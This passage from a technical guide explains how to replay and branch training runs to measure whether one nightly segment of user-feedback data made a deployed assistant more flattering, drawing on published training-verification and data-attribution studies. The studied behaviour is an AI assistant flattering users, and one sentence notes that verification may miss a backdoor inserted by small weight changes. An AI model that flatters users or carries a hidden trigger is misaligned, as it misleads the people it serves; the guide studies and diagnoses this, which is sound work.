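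If the original run did not use deterministic kernels, turning them on now does not reproduce its log. The new replays can match each other exactly, but the original run's order of additions is lost.

### The control replay as the first test

The control replay should begin with a single update. The loss on the first batch depends on the restored weights and the batch, but not on the optimizer. If this loss differs from the log by more than rounding error, the company should check the weights, the data and any random choices within the model. If it matches but the next losses quickly diverge from the log, the optimizer memory, learning rate or scaler is a more likely cause. If the first mismatch appears at the start of a new night, that suggests a problem with the data order or a change in settings.

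If the early losses agree, the company can continue to the next saved checkpoint and compare hashes of the weights. Equal hashes mean that the replay reproduced the weights bit for bit, so the log can serve as the comparison arm. To measure the effect at the end of segment 60, the company would then only need to run the branch, with 19 nights' worth of data instead of 39.

This saving depends on the whole continuation being reproducible, including nights after a software update or a move to new machines. If the company saved the full training state every night, it can replay each night separately. If every replay ends in exactly the state the next night started from, the whole continuation is reproducible. Replaying all 20 nights takes as much compute as a full control replay, although the nights can run in parallel. Checking fewer nights takes less compute but can miss a problem. If two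 of the 20 nights do not reproduce, a random check of five will miss both about 55% of the time.

Replaying each night separately is less useful when the replays match the logged run only approximately. Each replay starts from the logged weights, so it doesn't show how far a continuous replay would drift over 20 nights.

If the control replay does not match the log exactly, the company should repeat it several times without changing anything. The spread of the results gives a noise floor, the size of difference that can arise even with the same training data. The company must then compare runs with altered data against fresh control runs instead of the log.

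### Example – two ways to miss the log

Suppose the logged assistant flattered in 14.0% of the 500 test replies at the end of segment 43. The company runs three control replays and gets 13.6%, 14.2% and 14.4%. The logged rate is within their range, so rounding could explain the mismatch. Because the replays differ by up to 0.8 percentage points, a single branch that differs from a control by 0.5 points would be no evidence that segment 41 mattered.

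Suppose the three replays give 11.6%, 11.8% and 11.6%. They agree closely but are more than 2 points below the logged value. More replays would only confirm this gap, so the company should look for a missing item, such as a setting that changed on night 42, before it runs a branch.

The noise floor also limits which effects a tester can study. Lee and colleagues measured changes in loss with a standard deviation as small as 0.000006, using an evaluation precise to about 0.000001. If reruns had differed by 0.02, as in the study of one-bit weights, the noise would have been more than 3,000 times that standard deviation.

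### How verification research sets a tolerance

Researchers who verify training have a similar problem when they rerun training between saved checkpoints to confirm that a developer used the declared data. Even if the developer was honest, the rerun may not match the original exactly, so they need a tolerance for the difference.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the mismatch relative to how far the weights moved:

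error = distance(W′, W) / average of distance(W′, W₀) and distance(W, W₀)

Here W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the stretch, W is the logged result and W′ is the rerun's result. Distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding weights. An error of 0.01 means that the distance between the two results is about 1% of the distance training moved the weights.

The experiments used a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint saved every 1,000. Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one stretch of training, either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more from GitHub, a site for computer code. They then reran the stretch on the declared data and plotted the results. The rerun's weights were visibly farther from the reported weights than honest repeats were from each other. The same test on a 70-million-parameter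 model from the Pythia series detected an addition of just 1/32 (about 3%).

This is encouraging for branching, because a branch usually withholds much more than 3% of a stretch. But both models are small, and each test covered only one stretch. If a rerun exceeds the tolerance, Choi and colleagues also recommend repeating it to see whether the reported weights are a clear outlier among the repeats. The company can use the same check to tell a restoration error from noise.

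Their full protocol does not apply to online learning, because it protects against forged histories only if the data order is fixed beforehand, and the developer does not know the data in advance. An outside auditor who suspects that the company altered its log needs this protection, but a company replaying its own honest log does not.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) measures error as the distance between the original and rerun results, divided by how far the rerun moved. To set the tolerance, the verifier trains a reference model, reruns stretches of that training, and multiplies the largest error by ten, with a minimum tolerance of 0.0001. The verifier then reruns ten randomly chosen 50-step stretches of the submitted training and accepts them if every error is below the tolerance.

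For a small image classifier, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, because some of its GPU calculations were not exactly reproducible. The largest honest errors in the reference runs must therefore have been between about 0.005 and 0.084, or 0.5% to 8.4% of the distance the weights moved. If the developer never computed a stretch, and the weights at its start and end are the same, its error is 1.

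A tolerance this wide can hide a large omission. In one case, the developer had computed only the first 35 of a stretch's 50 steps, but the stretch passed because the error was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65. The rule also rejected about 3% of honest runs of the image classifier. All the models had at most about 500,000 parameters, so these figures don't show how large the errors would be in a modern assistant.

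A tolerance for catching fraud is also too loose for a branch test. A verifier mainly needs to tell honest training from missing or altered training, while the company needs its noise to be small compared with the effect of segment 41. The company should therefore measure its own noise floor rather than use a fraud-detection threshold.

### Why similar weights can behave differently

A replayed model whose weights end within 1% of the logged weights may still flatter noticeably more or less than the logged model. The 1% measures the combined difference across all the weights, but a behaviour may depend strongly on a small change in a few of them. Choi and colleagues warn that their method cannot detect attacks that change the weights only slightly, which could include inserting a backdoor, a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour.

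A large distance between two models' weights doesn't by itself prove that the models behave differently. If two units in the same layer swap places along with all their connections, the weights change but the outputs do not. Even a layer of ten units can be arranged in over 3.6 million equivalent ways. Replays from one checkpoint are unlikely to differ in this particular way.

Ahmed and Abbas, for example, compared behaviour directly when they converted their smaller classifier into a file for mobile software. They ran it on the same 16,363 images before and after the conversion. Six answers changed, all of them close calls. Two correct answers became wrong, three wrong answers became correct, and one wrong answer changed to another wrong answer, so the number of correct answers rose by only one.

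The company should compare replies to individual drafts as well as the overall flattery rate, because two assistants can both flatter in 19% of replies but on different drafts. If the assistant samples its words randomly, the company should also hold that randomness fixed or generate several replies per draft. Otherwise, random differences between replies will add noise to the comparison.

### Deciding what the replay permits

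Before seeing the replays, the company should decide what size of effect would matter, such as a 2-percentage-point change in flattery. It should judge any gap against that effect size and measure the gap at the same horizon as the planned comparison.

| Result of the control replays | What the company can do |
|---|---|
| Exact match with the log | Use the log as the comparison arm and run only the branch, with the same code and hardware as the replay |
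| Small gap, and the replays also differ little from each other | Compare branches with fresh control runs, and do not attribute differences within the noise floor to the segment |
| Large gap, but the replays agree with each other | Look for a missing or incorrect item. If it cannot be recovered, branches can test the segment's effect in the restored run but not in the deployed assistant |
| Large gap, and the replays also disagree with each other | Use deterministic kernels, choose a shorter horizon or run many more replicates. Until then, make no claim about the segment |

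## Withholding the segment while keeping the rest of training the same

Once its control replay is good enough, the company can build the branch that leaves out segment 41. It can skip that night's steps, run the steps with the segment's gradient set to zero, or run them on other data. All three keep the assistant from learning from segment 41, but they leave the optimizer in different states and can give quite different measurements of the segment's effect.

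### What each method changes

| | Skip the steps | Zero the gradient | Replace the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | Falls by the length of the segment | Same | Same |
| Learning-rate schedule | Shifts, unless the tester moves the step counter forward | Same | Same |
| Momentum | Stays frozen until the next step | Fades, and keeps moving the weights as it does | Takes in the replacement's gradients |
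| Weight decay | Stops for the length of the segment | Continues | Continues |
| Batch boundaries | Same, if the segment fills whole batches | Same | Same, if the replacement has the same length |
| Data mixture | Loses the segment's share | Loses the segment's share | Gains the replacement's share instead |

To skip the steps, the company restores the checkpoint from the end of segment 40 and goes straight to segment 42. Before training resumes, it should move the step counter past segment 41 so that later segments keep their original learning rates. Suppose each segment has 1,000 steps, and the learning rate falls in a straight line from 0.0001 at the start of segment 41 to zero at the end of segment 60. If the company doesn't move the counter forward by 1,000, the branch starts segment 42 at a rate about 5% higher than the original run's, and starts segment 60 at 0.00001, twice the original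 rate. The company should also load the random-number states that the original run had at the start of segment 42.

Moving the counter does not change the optimizer's velocity. The branch therefore starts segment 42 with velocity left over from segment 40's last batches, which 1,000 steps on segment 41 had almost completely replaced in the logged run. With a momentum factor of 0.9, less than 1% of this leftover velocity remains after 44 steps, so it probably matters little 19 nights later.

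With a zero gradient, the training program reads the batch, fills the gradient with zeros and still runs the optimizer. Under SGD with momentum, the weights keep moving because of the velocity built up in earlier steps. If the gradient stays at zero and the momentum coefficient is 0.9, they travel about nine times the length of the last real step before they stop.

This is harmless for a few steps, but a whole night of it would put AdamW in a state that ordinary training never reaches. With the common decay factor of 0.999, 1,000 zero gradients shrink s, the average of squared gradients, to 37% of its old value. When segment 42 starts, the same m then moves a weight about 65% further than before. Weight decay also continues with no gradient to offset it, which shrinks every weight by about 1% over the night at a learning rate of 0.0001 and a λ of 0.1.

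PyTorch users can also use the wrong method by accident. If a weight's gradient is missing instead of zero, PyTorch's optimizers don't update that weight, so the branch skips the step.

Replacing the data gives every step a real gradient and keeps the optimizer in its normal range, but the result is then a comparison between segment 41 and its replacement. Suppose segment 41 adds 6 percentage points to the assistant's flattery, and the replacement conversations, which also reward praise, add 5. The measured effect of segment 41 would be 1 point instead of 6.

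The tester also has to find suitable replacements. To suppress a fact, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the matching documents with unrelated ones from the next stretch of training data, and they measured the model before it reached that next stretch. A longer branch would train on the replacements twice unless the tester also changed the later data. The company could instead use conversations from around day 41 that it logged but never trained on.

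Nadkarni and colleagues warn that replacing many documents can alter word frequencies and subject matter as well as the targeted content. They replaced 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents when they targeted those that mention both halves of a fact, and 17.3% to 43.7% when they targeted those that mention either half. The larger replacement stopped the model from learning the facts at all. To check for side effects, they tested the model on facts they had not targeted, and its accuracy hardly changed. The company could run a similar check by testing the branch on a skill that should have nothing to do with flattery, such as arithmetic.

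Matching the number of steps does not keep the mixture the same either, as Lee and colleagues found when they deleted whole types of training text.

### Example – one weight and three steps

This model has a single weight, θ. Its loss is half the squared distance to a target, ½(θ − target)², so the gradient is θ − target. The learning rate is 0.1 and the momentum factor is 0.9, which makes each step

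v ← 0.9 v + (θ − target), then θ ← θ − 0.1 v

The checkpoint has θ = 2 and v = 1. The segment is step 1, which has a target of 3. Steps 2 and 3 have a target of 1.

In the logged run, the gradient at step 1 is 2 − 3 = −1. The velocity becomes 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and θ rises to 2.01. The next two steps lower it to 1.7434. The table gives θ after each step. The effect is the final θ of the logged run minus the final θ of the branch.

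| | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Effect of the segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged run | 2.0100 | 1.9180 | 1.7434 | |
| Skip step 1 | 2.0000 | 1.8100 | 1.5580 | 0.185 |
| Zero the gradient at step 1 | 1.9100 | 1.7380 | 1.5094 | 0.234 |
| Replace the target 3 with 1 | 1.8100 | 1.5580 | 1.2754 | 0.468 |

Every method finds that the segment raised θ, but the largest effect is 2.5 times the smallest.

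Skipping step 1 leaves θ at 2 and v at 1 until step 2. Using a zero gradient at step 1 instead reduces v to 0.9 and lowers θ to 1.91. The two effects differ by 0.049 only because the old velocity acts for one more step in the zero-gradient case, so the difference does not depend on the segment's target.

Replacement changes the gradient at step 1 from −1 to +1, twice the change from −1 to 0, so its effect is exactly twice the zero-gradient effect. The size of the effect depends on the replacement target. A target of 2, for example, would have given a gradient of zero and the same result as the zero-gradient branch.

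The replacement branch also reaches the same values as the skipping branch, one step earlier. If the skipping branch trained for one more step with a target of 1, it would reach 1.2754 too. So about 60% of the replacement effect comes from one more step of the later kind of training. A tester who reports 0.468 as the harm done by the target of 3 would include the benefit of that extra step.

### Removing examples that share a batch

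Segment 41 fills whole batches, but disputed data often share a batch with other data. The company might suspect only 300 of that day's conversations, or it might have mixed some of them into the update on night 50. If it deletes these conversations from the data file, every later example moves up to fill the gap. In the table, each letter stands for a training example, and the batch size is four.

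| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged run | A B C D | E F G H | I J K L |
| Delete B | A C D E | F G H I | J K L M |
| Mask B | A – C D | E F G H | I J K L |

Deleting one example moves the first example of every later batch into the batch before it. If the tester deleted all of batch 1 this way, each later step would use the data that the logged run used one step later. The model would still see nearly the same examples, but at different learning rates and with different weights.

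Shuffling can make this worse. Many programs shuffle the data with a fixed random seed, but even with the same seed, removing one example can change the whole order. Language-model training also tends to join documents end to end and cut the result into blocks of equal length. Deleting a 100-token document moves every later cut by 100 tokens, and replacing it with a document of another length also moves the cuts.

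Masking avoids all of this. Lee and colleagues write the gradient of a batch as a weighted sum:

gradient of the batch = w₁ g₁ + w₂ g₂ + w₃ g₃ + …

Each g is the gradient of one block of text. Its weight, w, is 1 if the block is included and 0 if the tester has withheld it. A withheld block keeps its place in the batch, so no other block moves. Masking the block this way also keeps the batch the same size, which avoids the rounding differences that a smaller batch can cause. The retraining runs also start from the stored optimizer state and keep the original data order.

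Many training programs average the gradients instead of adding them, so the tester has to decide what to divide by after masking an example. Suppose four examples have gradients of 2, 4, 6 and 8, which average 5. If the tester masks the 8 and still divides by four, the result is 3. If the program divides by the three remaining examples, the result is 4, the same as if the masked example had been replaced with one whose gradient is the average of the other three. To measure what the masked example contributed, the tester should keep dividing by the original four.

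The same choice arises in language-model programs, which often average over tokens. If the program divides by the number of remaining tokens, masking one long conversation in a batch of short ones could greatly increase the weight of the others.

An example can also affect the update indirectly, not just through its own gradient. Some reinforcement-learning methods compare each reply's reward with the average reward for a group of replies to the same prompt. If the tester masks a reply but leaves its reward in that average, the reply still influences what the model learns from the rest of the group, so the tester should also remove its reward from the average.

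The branch should recompute gradient clipping instead of copying the scale from the log. Clipping scales down the whole batch's gradient when it is too large, so one extreme example can reduce the influence of all the others. If the tester removes that example, the others count for more, which is a real consequence of the removal.

### When the optimizer state is missing

Some checkpoints contain only the weights. With such a checkpoint, the tester in the example would know that θ is 2 but not that v is 1, and would probably start with v at zero. The next table compares the logged data with the replacement target of 1.

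| | Final θ with the logged data | Final θ with the replacement | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep v in both runs | 1.7434 | 1.2754 | 0.468 |
| Reset v in the branch only | 1.7434 | 1.4860 | 0.257 |
| Reset v in both runs | 1.9540 | 1.4860 | 0.468 |

If the tester resets v only in the branch and compares the result with the log, the measured effect is 45% too small. The old velocity was pushing θ down, so the branch ends 0.2106 too high without it. Resetting v only in the control would cause an equal error in the other direction, making the effect appear to be 0.679. If both runs start with v at zero, both end 0.2106 too high, and subtracting one result from the other cancels the error.

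The errors cancel because the example is linear. Every step multiplies θ and v by fixed numbers and adds a term that depends on the target. So the starting velocity adds the same amount to the final θ whatever the target is, as long as both runs take the same number of steps.

Skipping does not meet this last condition. The starting velocity acts for three steps in the control but only two in the skipping branch, so the reset errors differ. When both runs start with v at zero, the skipping branch ends at 1.7200 and the effect is 0.234 instead of 0.185. This equals the zero-gradient effect, because there is no old velocity to carry through step 1.

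A neural network's gradient is a nonlinear function of its weights, so even with plain momentum the errors cancel only approximately. They cancel much less well with AdamW because its update divides m by √s, so the starting value of s changes how far every later gradient moves the weights.

Suppose one weight's recent gradients were about 10 in size, so s is about 100, and m is zero. The decay factors are 0.9 and 0.999. A logged gradient of −1 then raises the weight by 0.01 times the learning rate, and a replacement gradient of +1 lowers it by the same amount. After one step, the weight differs between the two runs by 0.02 times the learning rate.

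If the tester resets m, s and AdamW's step counter in both runs, the first step divides each gradient by its own size, because AdamW corrects its averages for starting at zero. The two runs move a full learning rate in opposite directions and end up two learning rates apart, 100 times the correct difference. Resetting m and resetting s each account for a factor of ten.

The size of the gradient also doesn't affect how far that first step moves the weight. Gradients of 0.5 and 5 would both move it by one learning rate. Comparing two runs that both start with a fresh optimizer can therefore exaggerate the effect of data that only slightly influenced the original run.

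Deng and colleagues describe the same difficulty for attribution formulas that assume SGD. Under SGD, removing an example from a batch is equivalent to shifting the weights slightly after the step, but this is not true under AdamW. By contrast, they consider the batches, data order and learning-rate schedule easy to match, because anyone with the training log can replay them.

A company that has lost AdamW's averages may be able to rebuild them roughly. It can load the weights from the end of segment 40, set the learning rate to zero, and run the optimizer on segment 40's batches again, which fills in the averages without changing the weights. After 1,000 batches, m is almost complete and s covers about 63% of its usual history. The gradients will be slightly off because the original run computed them with earlier weights, so the company should start the control and the branch from the same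 rebuilt state and check how closely the control follows the log.

### Two published ways to skip

Zhang and colleagues removed data from training in two ways, depending on whether it formed a whole stage or only a few steps.

In the experiments with whole stages, each stage was like a separate training job. One small image classifier was trained on handwritten digits in their normal position, then on digits rotated by 45 degrees, and then by 90 degrees. To test a stage, the researchers left it out and started the next one with momentum and schedule reset, as in the original pipeline.

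For smaller anomalies, they repeated the same training run and skipped individual updates. In one test, they had inserted a single image of a 4 at step 30 of a short run that contained no other 4s. In another, they had given wrong labels to five consecutive batches of 100 images, shifting each digit's label to the next digit. At each skipped step, the schedule advanced as normal but the momentum did not change.

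They left the momentum alone because the skipped gradients were not available. But the zero-gradient method lets the velocity fade without a new gradient. In the three-step example, this choice alone changes the effect from 0.185 to 0.234. Anyone who reports a skipping result in a paper or audit should therefore state how they handled the momentum.

The whole-stage procedure suits the flattery case only if each nightly update is a new job with a fresh optimizer and its own schedule. If one optimizer has been running for all 60 nights, the company should keep the optimizer state from the end of segment 40 and advance the schedule.

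### Pythia's pronoun experiment

An early test of this kind on language models replaced part of the training data. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained 16 language models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, and released 154 checkpoints of each along with a tool for reconstructing the exact training batches. Researchers could then restart a model near the end of its training and change only part of the remaining training data.

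*Pythia: A Suite for Analyzing Large Language Models Across Training and Scaling* tested whether the pronouns in training text affect a model's gender bias. The researchers took models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and loaded the weights and optimizer state saved 21 billion tokens before the end of training. They then retrained each model on the remaining text, which made up the last 7% of training, or about 10,000 steps. They replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones and kept the rest of the text and its order the same. They also repeated the experiment with the 1.4-billion-parameter model over the last 63 billion tokens, or 21% of training.

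They measured bias with two tests. In WinoBias, a model identifies which occupation a pronoun refers to, and the test measures whether it chooses the stereotypical answer more often. This tendency fell at every model size, and the largest model went from choosing stereotypical answers more often to choosing anti-stereotypical ones more often. CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities a model gives to a stereotyping sentence and a less stereotyping version of it. Bias on this test also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which were more biased to begin with. Scores on LAMBADA, a general language test, changed only slightly.

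Biderman and colleagues kept the number of steps, the schedule and the order of the data the same. They point out that comparing models trained on two different datasets would have changed many other things at once. Scores on CrowS-Pairs, one of their measures of bias, moved up and down during training, and the researchers leave open whether the bias itself was changing or the test was unreliable.

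The experiment swapped masculine pronouns for feminine ones, so its results do not separate the effect of removing masculine pronouns from the effect of adding feminine ones. The reversal in the largest model suggests that the added pronouns mattered, since withholding stereotyped text alone would more likely weaken a bias than reverse it. We therefore would not expect a branch that masked the masculine pronouns to give the same result. Masking would also be harder to interpret, because the model would no longer be trained to predict those pronouns but would still have them in its context.

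Other researchers can measure EleutherAI's *pythia intervention 70m deduped*, the retrained version of the smallest model. Its description recommends it only for studying the influence of gender pronouns.

Nadkarni and colleagues later ran a narrower version with OLMo 2. They changed pronouns only in documents that mention an occupation for which the model showed bias, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones for mostly male occupations and feminine with masculine for mostly female occupations. They retrained the 1-billion-parameter model for 500 steps and the 7-billion-parameter model for 150.

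The gap between accuracy on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences shrank in both models and for both groups of occupations, and it shrank more in the smaller model, which had more bias. Because swaps in both directions reduced the bias, a general increase in feminine pronouns cannot explain the result. Three runs of each condition also make hardware noise a less likely explanation.

### Choosing a method for segment 41

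The company should choose the method that matches what it wants to say about segment 41.

- **Would the assistant flatter less if the update on night 41 had never run?** Skip the steps and advance the schedule. Keep the optimizer state if the optimizer runs from night to night, and reset it if every night starts a new job.
- **How much did certain conversations add to updates that would have run anyway?** Mask those conversations in their original batches, including any later night that reused them, and keep dividing by the original batch size.
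- **Would the assistant flatter less if it had trained on an ordinary day's conversations instead?** Replace the segment with the same amount of data from comparable days, with a similar mix of requests.
- **Did the users' ratings cause the rise?** Keep the conversations and replace only the ratings. The company has to say what it replaced them with, such as ratings from reviewers who did not see the users' own.
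- **Is a particular attribution score correct?** Make the change that the score assumes. The scores that Lee and colleagues tested predict what happens when a block's weight falls to zero, so they call for masking. Zhang and colleagues score skipped updates, so their scores call for skipping.

Zeroing the gradient for the whole night is rarely a good choice with AdamW because of its effect on s and the weights. It works better for single examples and short stretches.

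If the company has enough compute for two branches, it should run both a skip and a replacement. Suppose that skipping segment 41 lowers the final flattery rate by 6 percentage points, but replacing it with an ordinary day's conversations lowers the rate by only 2. An ordinary day in its place would therefore add about 4 points. The attribution method correctly identified segment 41 as making the assistant more flattering, but replacing that day's conversations would remove only a third of the increase. The company would do better to look at how it turns users' ratings into training data every night.

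## How the difference between branches changes with the horizon

From segment 42 onwards, the branch and the control replay train on the same batches at the same learning rates. But they start that night with different weights, and each later update can shrink or widen the gap. So the company may find a 5-point difference in flattery the next morning and almost none after 19 nights, or the other way round.

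### How one update changes the gap

Suppose a model has a single weight and trains with plain SGD. The weight in the control differs from the weight in the branch by a small gap. Both runs compute a gradient on the same batch, but at slightly different points. The curvature, h, is how fast the gradient changes as the weight changes, so the two gradients differ by about h times the gap. Subtracting one run's update from the other's gives

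new gap ≈ (1 − η (h + λ)) × old gap

where η is the learning rate and λ is weight decay. If the loss curves upwards like a bowl, h is positive and the gap usually shrinks. If it curves downwards strongly enough to outweigh λ, the gap grows.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and h + λ equal to 1, each step multiplies the gap between branches by 0.9, so about 0.00003 of it remains after 100 steps. If h + λ is −0.04, each step multiplies the gap by 1.004, so it grows to 1.5 times its original size after 100 steps, 4.9 times after 400 and 54 times after 1,000.

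With momentum, the runs also differ in velocity, and each gap feeds into the other. Zhang and colleagues derive the rule for SGD with momentum and weight decay, which for one weight is

new weight gap ≈ (1 − η (h + λ)) × weight gap − η μ × velocity gap

new velocity gap ≈ (h + λ) × weight gap + μ × velocity gap

In a full model, h becomes the Hessian, a matrix of how each weight's gradient changes with every weight. The four coefficients become blocks of one large matrix for each step. Multiplying the gap at the end of the segment by the matrices of all later steps, in order, gives the gap at the horizon. Each matrix depends on that step's batch, so how much of segment 41's effect remains depends partly on the later data.

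Zhang and colleagues predict a change in behaviour by multiplying the predicted weight gap by the gradient of the behaviour measure. This leaves out any weight movement that doesn't affect that measure.

### Example – a gap that grows and then reverses

In the earlier example with one weight and three steps, the zero-gradient branch ended step 1 with a weight gap of 0.1 and a velocity gap of −1. The curvature was 1, the learning rate 0.1 and the momentum factor 0.9. Without momentum, the weight gap would shrink by 10% per step. With momentum, it changes as follows over a longer run.

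| After step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight gap | 0.100 | 0.180 | 0.234 | 0.259 | 0.179 | −0.015 | −0.156 |

A tester who stops after step 4 would conclude that the segment raised the weight by 0.26, but one who stops ten steps later would conclude that it lowered the weight by 0.16. These swings shrink by about 5% per step and have almost disappeared after 100 steps. They are a good reason not to measure a branch in the first few dozen steps after the segment.

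### Where the approximation stops working

The formulas use the curvature at the logged run's weights, which describes the branch well only while the two runs are close. If each night has 1,000 steps, a gap that grows by a factor of 1.004 per step would be more than 10³² times larger after 19 nights. No real gap grows that much, because the branch soon reaches weights where the curvature is different.

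The formula can also predict explosive growth that does not happen. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured the curvature of a small transformer during training and found several directions in which it was 5% to 14% above 2/η. Without weight decay, the factor in those directions is −1.1 or more negative, which would multiply a gap by at least about 14,000 in 100 steps if the curvature stayed constant. Farid warns that curvature above this limit does not by itself mean that training will diverge.

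As long as the approximation holds, higher numerical precision only delays the growth of an error. If a gap grows by a factor of 1.004 per step, it takes about 3,500 steps to grow from one millionth to 1. A gap that starts a thousand times smaller takes about 5,200 steps, less than two nights longer.

### What happens after a tiny change

Whether small gaps shrink or grow in real networks is a question for experiments. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested it with what they call a spawn-and-perturb design:

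1. Train a network to a chosen step and make two copies.
2. Add a small change to the weights of one copy.
3. Train both copies to the end with the same batch order, the same random alterations to the images and deterministic calculations.
4. Compare the final networks.

Without the small change, the two copies ended up identical, so any final difference between them came from that change. One kind of change imitated an extra training step on a random batch, which makes the experiment close to comparing a branch with a control that differs by a single update.

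Kwok and colleagues mainly measured the loss barrier. They moved in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and recorded how far the loss rose above a linear interpolation between the losses at the two ends. A barrier near zero means that the networks are in the same low-loss region, while a high barrier means that they reached different solutions, even if both classify images equally well.

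Most of the experiments trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, from random weights. Near the start of training, a tiny change to a single weight was enough to produce a barrier. The change was well below the noise that hardware can add, so two early runs meant to be identical could also separate on ordinary hardware. After just 0.5% of training, the same changes had much less effect. Halfway through, only changes as large as 10% of the initial weights produced a barrier.

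Reordering one network's units to match the other's did not remove the barriers. The copies also represented the same images differently internally, which suggests that they had learned somewhat different functions.

Pretrained networks were far more stable. Kwok and colleagues trained a larger classifier on one set of images, then fine-tuned it on another. When fine-tuning started from a late checkpoint, changing the weights by up to 1% of their initial scale left barriers of 0.01 or less.

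However, more pretraining did not always make language models more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining was the least stable. OLMo-1B, a small open language model, also became less stable with more pretraining when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. They suggest that a model may fit its pretraining data so closely that it becomes brittle. Each fine-tuning result averages only two runs, but the findings still give the company reason not to assume that long training has made its assistant insensitive to small changes.

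### Distances that barely depend on the size of the change

Kwok and colleagues also tracked the distance between the copies' weights. In one fine-tuning test, the final distance was 39.4 after a change of 0.001% of the initial weight scale and 40.4 after a change of 1%. If the linear approximation had held to the end, the second distance would have been 1,000 times the first.

A large distance between the branch and the control does not show that segment 41 was important, because a trivial change can leave two networks almost as far apart as a much larger change does. In that test the barriers were zero despite the distance, and in several of the fine-tuned language models distance and barriers were hardly related.

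Neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially as ResNet-20 trained. The curves for different sizes of change were so similar that the paper averages them. A short exponential phase could still have occurred near the beginning, since the smallest changes must have grown quickly.

### Why an earlier study found exponential growth

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, had reported the opposite. They continued training BERT and a residual image classifier from saved checkpoints. The altered runs gave 16 training examples extra weight at every step but kept the same batch order and random states. They plotted the logarithm of the distance between the altered and unaltered models' weights against the sum of the learning rates so far. The distance grew quickly at first and then more slowly, and they describe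 both phases as exponential.

One difference between the studies is that Kwok and colleagues changed the weights once, while Schioppa and colleagues kept pushing the runs apart. The table shows the one-weight formula's results for a push of size 1.

| Factor per step | One push, 100 steps later | One push, 1,000 steps later | A push at every step for 100 steps | A push at every step for 1,000 steps |
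|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | Almost 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.004 | 1.5 | 54 | 123 | 13,300 |

Repeated pushes can maintain a gap between the branches even where training would erase the effect of a single push. With a factor of 1, they make the gap grow in proportion to the number of steps. On a logarithmic plot, this gap rises steeply at first and then flattens, much like the two phases that Schioppa and colleagues saw.

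Their evidence for the later phase in BERT is that a straight line fitted the logarithm of the distance with an R² of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a line fitted to the logarithm of a gap that grows in proportion to the number of steps also has an R² of about 0.97 between steps 1,000 and 4,000.

The fitted growth rate also changed with the amount of extra weight. Under the linear approximation, doubling the extra weight would double the gap at every step but not change its growth rate. At least some of the runs had therefore probably moved too far apart for the approximation to hold.

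The horizontal axes differ too. Both studies lowered the learning rate while training their image classifiers. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, 75% of the summed learning rate has accumulated by the halfway point, so growth that is exponential in the summed learning rate slows down when plotted against steps.

These differences could explain much of the disagreement. The choice of model is less likely to explain all of it, because both studies used residual image classifiers trained with SGD. But neither study used the other's design, so the explanation is untested. A direct test would apply both kinds of change to the same checkpoint and record the distance at each of the first thousand steps.

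Kwok and colleagues' design is closer to the flattery test, because a branch that skips segment 41 trains on the same data as the control afterwards. The lasting push would better represent a branch that withholds one type of conversation every night.

### Why attribution scores get worse over time

Schioppa and colleagues also tested whether influence scores could predict the results of altered training. They calculated the scores at the starting checkpoint for 32 training examples and 16 test examples. For each training example, they slightly reduced its weight, continued training, and recorded at every step how much the loss on each test example changed.

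For BERT, the correlation between the scores and the measured changes was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For the image classifier, the correlation for one gradient-based score peaked at about 0.3 and faded more slowly. Training BERT with SGD instead of Adam also slowed the decline. The paper concludes that such scores can predict changes for only a limited number of training steps, and recommends reporting their accuracy as a function of the step.

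These scores used only the starting checkpoint, so they could not follow what later updates did to the gap. The method of Zhang and colleagues does follow the later updates, but it still assumes a small gap. They prove an upper limit on its error:

error ≤ C × D² × e^(2ηΛT)

Here D is the size of the initial gap created by the skipped steps, T is the number of steps from the start of the segment to the measurement, and Λ describes how fast training can stretch a gap. C depends on the loss and the behaviour measure. If training stretches gaps by a factor of up to 1.004 per step, the gap can grow 54-fold in 1,000 steps, while the limit on the error grows about 2,900-fold. Doubling the initial gap also quadruples the limit, so the guarantee is weaker for skipping a whole night than for skipping a single conversation.

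The actual errors can be much smaller than this limit. Zhang and colleagues compared their scores with the results of retraining on three larger problems, each with three stages. The correlation was lowest for the earliest stage on face images (0.55) and online comments (0.86), but for the last stage on chest X-rays (0.74). A longer horizon makes a score riskier to rely on, but the risk varies from case to case. LDS also tends to fall as the tested stretch of training gets longer.

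Branching remains a valid intervention at any horizon. If both runs are deterministic and differ only in segment 41, that segment caused the whole final difference. But as the horizon grows, the size of that difference may depend more on details such as the order of the later batches.

Running more branches shows how much the effect varies with such details, but it does not make a poor attribution score more accurate. If a score predicts the change after the first night well but the change after 19 nights badly, the company can still use it for the shorter period. The later mismatch does not prove that the branch was wrong.

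### Choosing the horizon

There is no single correct horizon, so the company should measure at several.

1. **Fix the horizons before training.** The company could use the ends of segments 41, 42, 43, 50 and 60. If the branch skips segment 41, its first measurement uses the checkpoint from the end of segment 40, and the company compares it with the control at the end of segment 41.
2. **Measure without disturbing the training.** The company should test saved copies of the models. If the test draws from the training program's random-number generator, it can change the batches that follow.
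3. **Run a second control replay.** The difference between the two controls gives a noise floor for each horizon.
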